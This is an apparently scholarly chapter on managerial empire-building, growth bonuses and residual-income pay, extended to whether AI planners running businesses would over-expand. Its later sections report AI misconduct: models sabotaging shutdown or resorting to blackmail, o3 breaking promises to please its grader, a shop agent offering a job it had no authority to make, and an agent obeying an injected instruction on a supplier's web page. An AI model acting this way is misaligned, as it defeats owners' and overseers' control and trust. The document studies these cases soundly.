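The raises in these studies were mostly informal, so a manager planning an acquisition could not count on one. Bakke and colleagues studied growth-promoting bonuses, which are specified in the contract in advance. Their data cover about 1,200 of the largest listed American companies each year from 2007 to 2017, and 4,989 acquisitions.

More than a third of the companies had growth bonuses at any given time, and 65% had them at some point. About 97% of the bonuses depended on sales. When a company offered these bonuses, its top executives together stood to receive an average of $3.2 million from them. Fewer than 3% of the contracts mentioned acquisitions or organic growth (growth without acquisitions), so revenue from acquired companies nearly always counted.

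A typical contract pays no bonus below a sales threshold, then a larger bonus as sales rise, up to a maximum. Suppose the threshold is 1,030 and the company will reach 1,020 without acquisitions. If it buys a business with yearly sales of 20 at the end of March, nine months of those sales count, which adds 15 and takes the company to 1,035. If it completes the purchase at the end of September, only 5 counts, and the executives miss the bonus. Managers who want the bonus therefore have an incentive to make small acquisitions and complete them early in the year.

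The data broadly fit this. In an average year, 21% of companies announced an acquisition. Growth bonuses for all the top executives raised the probability of an announcement by about 5 percentage points, roughly the 25% increase that Bakke and colleagues emphasise. After they adjusted for differences between companies, the increase was 4.4 points. Bonuses tied to earnings had no such effect.

The extra acquisitions were small. Deals worth 1% to 2% of the two companies' combined value became 1.8 percentage points more likely, and so did deals worth less than 1%. Larger deals did not become significantly more likely. Bonus targets usually require growth in the low to middle single digits, so a deal of 1% to 2% is about the size a manager would need to make up a shortfall. This explains the equal rise in the smallest deals less well, although several of them together could also make up a shortfall.

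Companies with growth bonuses were also 8% less likely to complete an acquisition in the last quarter of the financial year. When they bought listed targets, they completed the deal about 27 days (20%) faster. This speed is weaker evidence than the timing within the year, because companies with growth bonuses tend to make small cash deals, which usually close quickly anyway.

Bakke and colleagues also estimated what each buyer's sales would have been without its acquisition. In 140 cases, the buyer would have missed its bonus threshold by 5% or less, and in 30% of those cases the acquisition lifted it over the threshold. This shows that acquisitions can trigger bonuses, but not that managers planned it, because any purchase adds revenue and some buyers would cross the threshold even if nobody had thought about the bonus.

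The link between bonuses and acquisitions was over three times as strong in companies where the chief executive also chaired the board. It was also stronger in companies with more cash, as Jensen would expect.

AbbVie's purchase of Pharmacyclics is less typical than it seems. At $21 billion, the price was about a fifth of the companies' combined value, far above the usual 1% to 2%. But Pharmacyclics' main drug brought in only $754 million in 2015 after the purchase, about 3% of AbbVie's sales. If the bonus was the motive, AbbVie paid a very high price for a small increase in sales.

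Even with Pharmacyclics included, AbbVie's reported sales were $22.85 billion, short of the chief executive's target of $24.1 billion. AbbVie reached the target exactly by adjusting its sales upwards for changes in exchange rates.

### The exchange-rate test

Companies with growth bonuses might have made more acquisitions anyway, for instance because their boards wanted growth. To isolate the bonus's effect, Bakke and colleagues used falls in the dollar, which bring a manager closer to a sales target without changing the company's plans.

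If an American company sells in Europe and the dollar falls, the same sales in euros are worth more dollars. The average exporter in the data made 40% of its sales abroad, so a 5% fall in the dollar adds about 2% to its revenue, roughly as much as a small acquisition. A manager who buys companies to reach a sales target then has less reason to buy one.

A weak dollar can affect acquisitions in other ways too. It gives exporters more cash, and it may come at a time when all companies are buying more or less than usual. The test therefore compares four groups. These are the estimated changes in the yearly probability of an acquisition when the dollar fell by more than 5%, measured against companies with neither exports nor growth bonuses:

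| | No growth bonus | Growth bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't export | 0 (the comparison group) | +4.8 points |
| Exports | +5.2 points | +1.0 point |

Companies with growth bonuses moved 4.8 points ahead of those without among non-exporters, but fell 4.2 points behind among exporters, a statistically significant difference of 9.0 points. Bakke and colleagues conclude that managers buy companies to reach their growth targets and hold back when exchange-rate changes are enough to reach them.

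The result supports them, but less clearly than the 9 points suggest. More than half of the effect comes from companies that don't export. Those with growth bonuses bought more when the dollar was weak, which the theory doesn't explain. Exporters with growth bonuses didn't clearly buy less than usual, but they didn't increase their buying as other exporters did. The sample also covers only eleven years, so it can't contain many sharp falls in the dollar.

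AbbVie removed exchange-rate effects before calculating its chief executive's bonus, so a weaker dollar wouldn't have made the target easier to reach. If many exporters do the same, the test should underestimate the effect, which makes an estimate as large as 9 points harder to believe.

Groen-Xu (2024), in *Discussion of Bakke-Kronlund-Mahmudi-Virani*, liked the idea but argued that the study should estimate how many acquisitions follow from a given shortfall in sales. The researchers could use exporters without growth bonuses to estimate how much exchange rates move sales, then measure acquisitions against that amount. The published comparison gives the direction of the effect but not this rate.

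### Did the boards want the acquisitions?

Groen-Xu also asked whether boards had intended these effects, and Bakke and colleagues think they had not. A board that wanted growth by any route should have welcomed large acquisitions as well as small ones, and had little reason to care which quarter a deal closed in.

This is evidence against the explanation that managers are obeying a board that wants as much growth as possible, but it is weaker evidence if the board wants 5% growth this year. A manager obeying that order would also buy small companies, finish early and relax if a weak dollar supplied the revenue. The exchange-rate test therefore shows that the target affects what managers do, but not whether they want the bonus or simply want to deliver the number.

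The contracts give mixed evidence. Boards could easily have left out acquired revenue, but almost none did. Bakke and colleagues read how a sample of companies had calculated bonuses after mergers and found none that subtracted acquired sales. Some did adjust earnings so that merger costs wouldn't reduce executives' bonuses. Those boards had clearly thought about how acquisitions affect pay, so they probably didn't just forget to adjust sales. They may have wanted the acquisitions or been generous to their executives.

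Boards were more likely to introduce growth bonuses after acquisitions that investors had welcomed, but no more likely to drop them after acquisitions that investors had disliked. Bakke and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn. But a board would also keep the bonus if it wanted the growth or didn't trust the market's first reaction.

Bakke and colleagues cite research suggesting that revenue bonuses can also be useful, either by committing a company to compete aggressively or by stopping managers from neglecting investments that are slow to pay off. Most likely, many boards wanted some growth, expressed this as a revenue target, and got more small acquisitions than they would have without the target.

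These bonuses are the closest human case to a growth mandate, but they stop increasing once sales reach the maximum.

### Did the shareholders lose?

The claim that the deals destroyed value depends on share prices, unlike the findings on how often companies made acquisitions, how large these were and when they closed. When companies with growth bonuses bought listed targets or parts of listed companies, their average announcement return was −0.21%, compared with 0.64% for other buyers. After adjustments, the gap was about 1 percentage point, or about half that or less when the sample included private targets.

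The buyers didn't seem to overpay, since the premiums were similar after adjustment for other differences. The combined value of buyer and target rose less, so Bakke and colleagues conclude that managers with growth bonuses chose worse targets. That conclusion also rests on announcement returns, which are poor evidence of how acquisitions turn out.

The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. If a purchase costs 1.5% of the buyer's value and the buyer's shares fall by 1%, shareholders have lost two-thirds of the price, which is possible but would make it a remarkably bad purchase. Investors may instead have taken the deal as a sign that the company couldn't grow by itself. Bakke and colleagues reply that companies with growth bonuses had similar past growth and, if anything, higher market values relative to their book values, but they accept that this doesn't fully rule out the explanation.

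They also calculate that in deals for listed targets, an executive's bonus rose by an average of about $212,000, while the executive's shares and options lost about $18,000. The loss was small because their companies' share prices fell by only 0.05% on average. These executives gained or lost about $350,000 for each 1% change in the share price, so a fall of just 0.6% would have offset the bonus increase.

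By this rough estimate, the average executive loses more on their own shares than they gain from the bonus when an acquisition lowers the share price by more than 0.6%. A large, bad acquisition can easily do that, but a purchase worth 1% of the buyer would do so only if more than half the price were wasted. Share ownership is therefore weakest at deterring small acquisitions, the kind that growth bonuses seem to encourage.

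### Charging managers for capital

Bakke and colleagues suggest a simple repair: leave acquired sales out of the target. This would remove the reward for buying revenue, but a manager could still build unprofitable plants or cut prices too far, like the manager in Baumol's model. A more thorough repair changes the target from sales to residual income:

Residual income = operating profit after tax − (cost of capital × capital used)

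The amount subtracted is the capital charge. If owners could earn 10% elsewhere, a manager who uses $100 of their money for a year must earn more than $10 before the result counts as a gain.

Take the plant from the start, which costs 100, lasts one year and brings in 88. Its profit is 88 − 100 = −12, and its residual income is −12 − 10 = −22. Discounted by one year, that is −22/1.10 = −20, exactly its net present value. The table adds two better plants and ignores tax:

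| Revenue after one year | Profit | Residual income | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | −12 | −22 | −20 |
| 106 | 6 | −4 | −3.6 |
| 121 | 21 | 11 | 10 |

A revenue bonus rewards all three plants. A profit bonus rewards the second and third, even though the second loses the owners money. A bonus based on residual income rewards only the third.

Companies have used the idea for a long time, and in the late 1980s the consulting firm Stern Stewart began selling a version called economic value added. Wallace (1997), in *Adopting residual income-based compensation plans*, tested whether managers respond to it. The study compared 40 companies that began paying managers for residual income with 40 similar companies that kept traditional plans. Biddle, Bowen and Wallace, in *Evidence on EVA®*, summarise the changes relative to the second group:

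- New investment fell by 21%, and sales of assets rose by 100%.
- Share buybacks rose by 112% per share, while dividends hardly changed.
- Sales relative to assets rose by 14%.
- Residual income rose by nearly $190 million a year on average.

An owner worried about empire-building would want these changes, but a cut in investment helps owners only if the abandoned projects were bad, and the study couldn't establish whether they were. Companies also chose to adopt the plans, and many may have reorganised in other ways at the same time. The adopters had already been investing more than the comparison companies, so some might have cut back anyway. Biddle and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which Chris Hogan and Craig Lewis argued that managers adopted these plans when they already expected higher profits, and found that adopters didn't significantly outperform similar companies for shareholders.

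The effect also seems to depend on what the company rewarded before. Suppose a division earns 150 on capital of 1,000, a return of 15%, and can invest 200 more at 13%. Owners who need a 10% return want the investment, but a manager paid for the rate of return will refuse it because the division's average would fall to 14.7%. Residual income would rise by 6, so switching the manager to that measure should increase investment. A manager paid for profit would have accepted even a 5% return, so switching that manager to residual income should reduce investment. *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?* found that companies switching from these two measures changed their investment in opposite ways, though the results for each group alone were weaker and mixed.

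Biddle and colleagues found that residual income explained only 7% of the variation in yearly share returns, while ordinary earnings explained 13%. This doesn't make residual income a bad basis for pay, because a bonus is meant to make managers careful with capital today, not to inform investors about the company's future.

Managers can be too careful with capital. One large manufacturer reportedly became willing to pay up to 15% more for parts to hold fewer in stock. At a capital charge of 10% a year, a 15% premium saves money only if the parts would otherwise have sat in stock for more than a year and a half, unless storage is expensive or the parts go out of date.

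The charge can also discourage good projects that pay off late. Suppose a project costs 100 and brings in nothing in its first year and 132 in its second, for a net present value of about 9. If the company writes off half the cost each year, residual income is −60 in the first year and +77 in the second. A manager who expects to leave after one year will turn it down. Companies can hold back part of each bonus and pay it later, which helps with two-year projects but less with ten-year ones. According to Biddle and colleagues, Boeing used a measure based on projected cash flows, because the benefits of a large aircraft order might take five or ten years to reach its accounts. That deals with the delay, but the bonus then depends on forecasts, which often come from the managers who want the project.

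## 2018 to 2026: the comparison between managers and AI systems

Bonuses, shareholdings and capital charges work on someone who wants to be paid. An AI planner has no salary or career, so what economists have learned about managers may not apply to it. Researchers have argued about this since 2018, at first without any AI systems capable of running a business to study.

### A reward as a contract

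*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019), condensed from a longer 2018 paper, compares contracts with the goals designers give AI systems. In reinforcement learning, designers train a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does, and the rule that sets these rewards serves as the employment contract. A perfect contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance, but nobody can write one.

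People who write contracts can't foresee everything, and thinking through rare cases takes a lot of work. Courts also can't check some of the things the parties care about. Designers of AI systems face similar limits. They overlook side effects, run out of time, or want something that no known technique can teach. Badly specified goals therefore often result from these limits rather than from carelessness, and more care won't fully prevent them.

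If an employer can measure only one part of a job, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest, and a weaker reward may work better. The comparison extends this result to AI planners. Revenue is easy to measure, unlike customers' goodwill, so a planner told to maximize revenue may do more harm than one told vaguely to run the shop well.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A manager told to double revenue could do it by selling $20 notes for $10, but any manager knows the owners don't want this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal was to build AI systems that can fill gaps the same way.

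Language models have since learned many human norms from text, and would probably recognize the problem with selling $20 notes at a loss. Common sense helps less with a plant that costs 100 and is worth 80, because human managers build such plants too. An owner also can't use the comparison between managers and AI systems to predict how large the loss will be.

### Could the loss be catastrophic?

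In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson considered how large the loss would be. He was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints to the police. In that future, the measures gradually stop reflecting what people care about. Christiano also feared that systems that seek influence would spread, as "companies obsessed with growth" do, until people lose control.

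Suppose delegation produces 100 and wastes 10. If a more capable agent doubles both figures, the owner keeps 180 instead of 90. For Christiano to be right, Hanson argued, waste would have to grow so much faster than output that the owner ends up worse off, and he knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supports this. Economists have found that delegation is harder when agents can hide their actions or coordinate with each other, but not when they are smarter. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to manage a kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer ones.

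Standard agency models assume that the owner can't see what the agent does but knows everything the agent could do. They can't show that nasty surprises are rare, because this assumption rules them out. The models also usually assume that the owner is as rational as the agent, and they assume that courts enforce whatever the two agree. So we can learn little from them about an owner who is much less capable than the agent, or about an agent that no court can restrain.

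The child monarch is a better test. Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483. His uncle Richard, an able administrator who was supposed to protect him, took the crown within three months, and Edward disappeared. This is one case and may not be typical, but it shows how much depends on whether anyone can hold the agent to the agreement.

Christiano's scenario may happen even if owners lose no more than usual to their agents. An agent that keeps 1% of what it handles takes little from each owner, but if it invests that 1% for decades, it may end up controlling a great deal. Agency models don't cover what it does next.

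None of this shows that catastrophe is likely. Agency models produce very different results when their assumptions change, so they are weak evidence in either direction. Competition might also favour owners, since software is easier to replace than a chief executive. A reply to Hanson's post cited Phelps and Ranson's *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), in which agents built on two older OpenAI models overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. That is evidence of conflict between principal and agent, but not of large losses.

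Empire-building can happen whichever side of this argument is right. Hanson accepts ordinary agency losses, and a wasteful plant is one of them. He thinks such losses probably grow roughly in line with the work that people delegate.

### A model in which the loss can be large

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, has built an agency model specifically for AI. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it from useful work to raising a proxy score, for instance by passing tests without solving the problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score, and diverts capacity up to the point where:

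m × (profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Here b is the diverted capacity, and ψ and b₀ describe how quickly the score rises. The term m is the share of profit that people expect to keep, allowing for the chance of an economy-wide disaster.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ψ = 10, b₀ = 1 and the marginal profit is 2. With no risk of disaster, m is 1 and the agent diverts 4 units, because 10/(1 + 4) = 2. In Pinter's model, diversion makes the disaster more likely. If m falls to 0.8 as a result, diversion rises to 5.25. Price changes reduce diversion instead. When firms have less useful AI capacity, they want fewer workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful capacity earns more. If the marginal profit rises to 2.5 while m stays at 1, diversion falls to 3.

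Depending on which effect is stronger, the economy can settle at a low or high level of diversion. So an agency model can produce severe losses after all, but only because Pinter assumes that diversion raises the risk of a shared disaster and that the disaster doesn't reduce the agent's score. To estimate the amount of diversion, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values rather than measuring them, and their central answers implied fairly little.

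The diverted capacity is also more like the thick carpets in Jensen and Meckling's paper than like an empire, because it reduces what the firm produces without making the firm too big.

### No appetite for empire

The legal scholar Noam Kolt considers a more practical case in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). A user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The goal stops at $1 million, so it isn't a growth mandate, but the user doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it should report back or whether it can delegate. Kolt finds agency theory useful for identifying such problems, but doubts that the usual solutions will work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

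Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, argue that an AI agent has no interests of its own, so it can't prefer leisure, perks or empire-building as a manager might. The owner still loses by delegating, because no instruction covers everything, the agent acts on information the owner never sees, and the owner sees the results but not the steps that led to them.

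Their example is an agent that reorders supplies for a manufacturer, at up to 50,000 rupees an order. A supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were for the full 50,000 rupees, the company would overpay by about 333,000 rupees, even though the agent has no preference for spending more.

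When AI agents delegate to each other, more of the owner's intent can be lost at each step. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that at an illustrative loss of 3% per step, a chain of ten agents loses about 26%. A planner at the top of such a chain is in much the same position as a company's headquarters. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) notes that each agent can hold only a limited amount of text in view, so different agents know different things.

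*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) also argues that an AI agent has no interest in gathering authority for its own sake, but concludes that this makes it an ideal tool for whoever sets its goal. A division manager who wants a bigger division could give that goal to a planner.

Both works assert, without testing it, that AI agents have no interests of their own. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model does. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves like one that pursues the intended goal.

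To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that included no safety training:

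| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's behavior depended heavily on what it believed its grader wanted. The trend was stronger in some tasks than in others, and the result may not carry over to models with safety training.

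This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI agent pursues only the goal its owner configured. But it isn't a drive to expand for its own sake either, because a model that tries to satisfy its grader would reject the bad plant if it predicted that graders penalize waste.

### The four sources in an AI planner

Suppose an AI planner runs the company that could build the plant costing 100 and worth 80. The planner might build it for any of the four reasons a human manager might, though some are much more plausible than others.

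A taste for size has the least support, since there doesn't seem to be an experiment in which a language model valued a large organisation for its own sake. But a planner can seek a bigger budget without such a taste, because money and staff help with almost any goal. Jensen's managers held on to cash for a similar reason. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites the long-standing argument that intermediate goals, such as gaining resources, can arise whatever the final goal is.

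Training could reward a planner for size. If developers trained it on simulated businesses and scored it on final revenue, it might learn to buy revenue, as some executives seem to do when their bonuses promote growth. It might then keep buying revenue for an owner who had asked for profit. Højmark and colleagues' results make this plausible, but their tests covered honesty and coding style, not investment.

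An AI planner can also overestimate a project without being overconfident. Suppose it looks at 100 companies, each of which costs 100 and is worth 90. Its estimates are right on average but typically miss by 10 in either direction. Its highest estimate will be about 115, and it will buy that company. If a human team with the same accuracy looked at only five of the companies, its highest estimate would be about 102. Roll's bidders had this problem when several of them competed for one target. A planner that searches very widely can have it without any competitors, unless it lowers its highest estimates.

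An order to grow doesn't require a mistake or a taste for size. Say the owner gives a planner 300 and tells it to increase revenue. These are the available projects:

| Project | Cost | Extra yearly revenue | Net present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the product | 100 | 40 | +20 |
| Hire a sales team | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Buy a competitor | 200 | 150 | −30 |

The planner hires the sales team and buys the competitor, which adds 240 in revenue and costs the owner 40. The owner would have preferred to improve the product, gain 20 and keep the other 200. The planner skips the product improvement because the money buys more revenue elsewhere, so the mandate produces both over-investment and under-investment. With another 100 the planner could do all three and add 280 in revenue, so it has a reason to ask for a larger budget. Someone who saw the acquisitions, hiring and requests for money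 might reasonably conclude that the planner likes running a big company.

Sometimes the owner wanted this expansion. If buying the competitor will let the company cut costs later, the estimate of the purchase's value should include those savings, and the −30 may be wrong. A charity might accept a loss of 40 to reach more people, and a sole owner might accept it just to run a bigger company.

The wording of the mandate isn't enough to tell which case applies, so a better check is whether the owner would still approve the plan after seeing the loss of 40 next to the 240 in revenue. Who gave the order also matters, because a chief executive who tells a planner to grow may want something the shareholders don't.

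### What AI systems do when they run a business

In *Project Vend* (2025), one of the few experiments with a real shop, Anthropic first let a version of its model Claude run a small automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month. In the part of the instructions that the developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic told the model to make a profit, warned it about bankruptcy, and said not to order far more stock than the store could hold. The model lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

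For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and added another AI agent as chief executive. One of this agent's messages reported that the shop had reached $2,649.20 of its $15,000 revenue target for the quarter, and ended with the words "Build the empire." (It also got the remaining gap wrong by $63.55.)

There was much less empire-building at the shop. It expanded to New York and London, but that was Anthropic's decision, made because employees outside San Francisco felt left out. The shopkeeper did once try to hire someone. After an employee reported thefts, it offered that employee $10 an hour to act as a security guard. It had no authority to make the offer, and the wage was below California's minimum. It backed down when someone objected.

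Most of the shop's trouble came from generosity to customers. After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful. The business still improved, and weeks with negative margins had largely disappeared by the end.

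Simulations allow many more trials, and a lot of them end in failure. In *CEO-Bench*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 models run a software startup for 500 simulated days, three times each, starting with $1 million. The models went bankrupt in 25 of the 48 runs. Only three models finished any run above $1 million, and none beat a simple set of fixed rules, which ended with $15.8 million. The rules had a slight advantage, because the researchers had searched for the settings that worked best in this simulation. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), which simulates 11 years at a lending company, only 16% of the models' trials lasted to the end.

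In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model running a simulated vending machine failed in a strange way. It treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. When it couldn't restock, it declared the business closed, then sent an urgent complaint about the fees it was still paying. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes a successor test that lasts a full year and adds suppliers who try to take advantage of the model.

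Passivity is also common. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and ended its best run with about $71,000. Some models in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* did little until the money ran out. This behavior resembles managers' preference for a quiet life more than empire-building, although nothing suggests that the models were avoiding trouble.

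Shrinking isn't always a failure, however. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base fall to zero by day 420 and finished with $11.3 million. The simulation scores only the cash left on the last day, so it can make sense to stop paying for customers before then.

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked five small or older models to move capital between a company's divisions. All five got their lowest scores for judging how bold to be, and a recurring fault was defaulting to caution when the situation was unclear. Each model tried each of the 13 scenarios only once. Because the task was to divide up a company's resources, a model could favour the wrong division but couldn't make the whole company too large.

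*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest overspending. Five models each ran a network of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. One of those products had no sales in that period, and the model ordered 80 more units when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. Storing the existing units cost about 65 yuan a day, at the simulation's rent of 0.03 yuan per unit per day, while some of the model's machines stood empty.

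DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned more gross profit later in its runs, but spent most of the gain on extra storage and visits to machines. It once paid 35 yuan to revisit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day. An owner would recognise this as growth that adds little to net profit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the opposite problem: its machines were empty 25% of the time, and it wasted almost no stock. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the fixed rules in all three of its runs, so a capable model can avoid both mistakes enough to do very well.

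The scoring may have made some of this waste look less harmful than it was. Shi and colleagues value unexpired stock at what it cost, so an unnecessary order hardly lowers the score until the goods expire.

Models can also take on too much work. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a simulated startup to run for a year, with $200,000 and a fixed staff. About a third of the available contracts came from clients who offered high pay and then added so much work that the deadline became almost impossible. Half of the models accepted these contracts more often than if they had chosen at random. Seven of the 12 ended the year, on average, with less money than they started with, while the best concentrated on one or two clients.

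A model that picks the contracts that look best but turn out worst makes the same error as a manager who buys the company with the highest estimate. It can make this error without any preference for a larger business.

### A direct test

None of these experiments directly tests over-expansion, and no published study appears to. In most of the simulations, the model's assigned goal is to finish with as much money as possible, which is close to what an owner would want. Most also limit how far the business can grow. A model that went bankrupt may have spent too much on growth or earned too little, and the final balance alone doesn't show which.

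Researchers could run a direct test by giving copies of one model the same simulated company and a list of projects whose value the researchers know. Some copies would be told to increase revenue, and others to increase the company's value. If only the first group bought bad projects, the instruction would be the cause. If both did, the researchers could check whether the model's forecasts had overestimated the projects. They could also give the company extra revenue, as a weak dollar does for exporters, and see whether the model stops buying projects. It should stop if it was given a fixed target, but not if it was told to keep growing.

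This would be better evidence than economists have ever had about a human manager, because they can't run the same chief executive twice. The forecasts would need some care, because a model's account of a decision may not match what produced it. Like a division manager, a planner might submit whatever projection gets the project approved. Researchers could get around this by using Højmark and colleagues' method to train one copy to believe that graders reward revenue and another to believe that they reward value, then comparing what the two copies buy.

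## Which corporate remedies would work on an AI planner

A company can restrain an empire-building manager by taking away the means to expand or by giving the manager a reason not to. Removing the money available to spend works on anyone, whatever they care about. Dismissal, bonuses and public embarrassment work only on someone who cares about a job, money or a good name. An AI planner may care about none of these, so the value of each remedy depends on whether it relies on the agent having such motives.

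Nobody seems to have tested the remedies on a planner with a growth mandate. Lawyers and economists have discussed applying several of them to AI agents in general, and a few experiments cover parts of the problem. For the rest, one has to infer from how the remedies work on people.

Such inferences need care because, as Kolt points out, corporate remedies mostly deal with motivation, whereas AI agents often cause harm through incompetence. A planner that can't tell a good project from a bad one won't choose better just because it has more to lose.

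### Less money to spend

Jensen wanted companies to pay out cash that their managers would otherwise waste. An owner could do the same to a planner by giving it a smaller budget, or by having the bank return any surplus each month. Neither method depends on the planner's cooperation, because it can't spend money the bank won't release.

AI agents that handle real money provide some evidence that mechanical limits matter. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of trading by two fleets of agents. A two-line rule that closed each position at preset prices did better than every policy in the study that left the exit to the agent's judgement. But a mechanical limit can also be wrong. A fixed setting determined how much the agents borrowed, even though the volatility of the markets varied by a factor of 5.7.

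The bank should enforce the spending limit, because an AI planner might not obey it. In Dai and colleagues' simulation, the models had to follow hard rules, such as a cap on how much each division could receive. They produced valid plans in 60 of 65 cases, which is good but not reliable enough for a spending limit.

Even a perfectly enforced limit can make things worse. Suppose a planner has 100 to spend and an instruction to maximise revenue. It can choose from three projects:

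| Project | Cost | Worth | Net present value | Extra yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | +20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 33 | +3 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 18 | −12 | 30 |

With a budget of 100, the planner funds all three projects and the owner gains 11. If the owner cuts the budget to 70 in the hope of getting rid of C, the planner can still afford any two projects. It funds B and C, which together bring in the most revenue (55, compared with 50 for A and C and 45 for A and B), and the owner loses 9.

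No other budget cut helps either. With a budget of 60 to 99, the planner still funds B and C. With 30 to 59, it can afford only one project and picks C, which loses 12. Below 30, it does nothing. If the owner instead leaves the budget at 100 and rejects C, the planner funds A and B, the owner gains 23, and 30 remains unspent.

The cut fails because this planner ranks projects by revenue per unit of cost, which here gives exactly the reverse of the owner's ranking. By contrast, the manager in Stulz's model funds the best projects first. If the planner ranked projects by value, a budget of 70 would pay for A and B, and the limit would work as Jensen intended.

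A planner told to pursue value might still choose badly when money is short. *AllocBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents with a limited budget know when to build a reusable tool, which uses some of the budget now but saves some on later tasks. Leading models could divide up a budget in the abstract, but failed to apply this skill when deciding whether to build tools. Training them on the abstract problem didn't reliably fix this failure. These are small investments compared with buying a company, but the result suggests an owner shouldn't assume a planner will make cuts in the right place.

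### Debt and the threat of bankruptcy

Interest and repayments on a loan also take money away from the planner, which has the same strengths and weaknesses as giving it a smaller budget. The threat of bankruptcy, however, works only on an agent that minds going bankrupt. A human manager minds because they would probably lose their job.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that people own and AI agents run. They argue that courts could discipline such a company by taking its assets, even if the agents in charge have no feelings about the loss. Almost any goal takes money and computing power, so an agent that can foresee running out of them has a reason to avoid it.

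This argument applies to a growth mandate, since a bankrupt company has no revenue to increase. It applies less well to a planner with a short deadline. If the instruction is to maximise this year's revenue, a bankruptcy next January doesn't count against the plan.

A planner that needs resources also has a reason to hoard cash, so the threat of bankruptcy might reduce reckless spending while making the planner more reluctant to return money to the owner.

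A planner can also go bankrupt by accident. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, both human experts completed the simulation, but 5 of the 11 models failed in every trial. The models succeeded in 24% of their attempts to raise money, while the experts succeeded in 75%. Newer models may do better, but a harsher penalty for failure probably wouldn't have helped the models tested.

Debt can even encourage over-investment. Suppose a company has 100 in cash and owes 90. If the planner does nothing, shareholders keep 10. It could instead put the 100 into a project that is equally likely to return 150 or 30. The project returns only 90 on average, but shareholders would get 60 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, for an average of 30. A planner that faithfully maximises the shareholders' wealth will take the gamble, and if the project fails, the lenders will bear most of the loss.

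Lawyers have long known about this problem, but *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020) warns that it could become much worse in companies run by algorithms. Human managers can be personally liable for reckless decisions, and these companies have none. The article considers making them hold more capital, but objects that losses will often use it up before creditors need it. Jensen would have had another objection, since the planner could spend the extra capital in the meantime. The article prefers compulsory insurance, because insurers would charge safer companies less.

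### The threat of replacement

Replacing a planner is much easier than replacing a chief executive, because there is no poison pill or severance pay and the owner may only need to change a setting. But the threat of a takeover is supposed to restrain managers before they do any damage, and it works only on an agent that wants to keep its position.

Some AI models have behaved as if they cared about being replaced. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and a version of Claude tended to blackmail people who seemed to be trying to shut it down. These are older models in artificial situations. If the results carry over to planners, they count against using the threat of replacement as a remedy, because the models resisted being replaced instead of doing a better job. Human managers sometimes react to a takeover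 threat in the same way.

An owner could try to strengthen the threat of replacement by choosing a planner that values its own survival. Kolt argues that this could backfire, since such an agent would have a reason to resist being switched off. An owner benefits more from being able to switch a planner off than from the planner fearing it, so the owner is better off with a planner that is indifferent to replacement.

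Actually replacing the planner doesn't depend on it fearing replacement, but may not change much. A new chief executive usually has different tastes and beliefs from the old one, but a fresh copy of the same model, given the same growth mandate and list of projects, will probably fund project C again. Even a different model may do so if it follows the instruction equally well, so the owner has to replace the mandate too.

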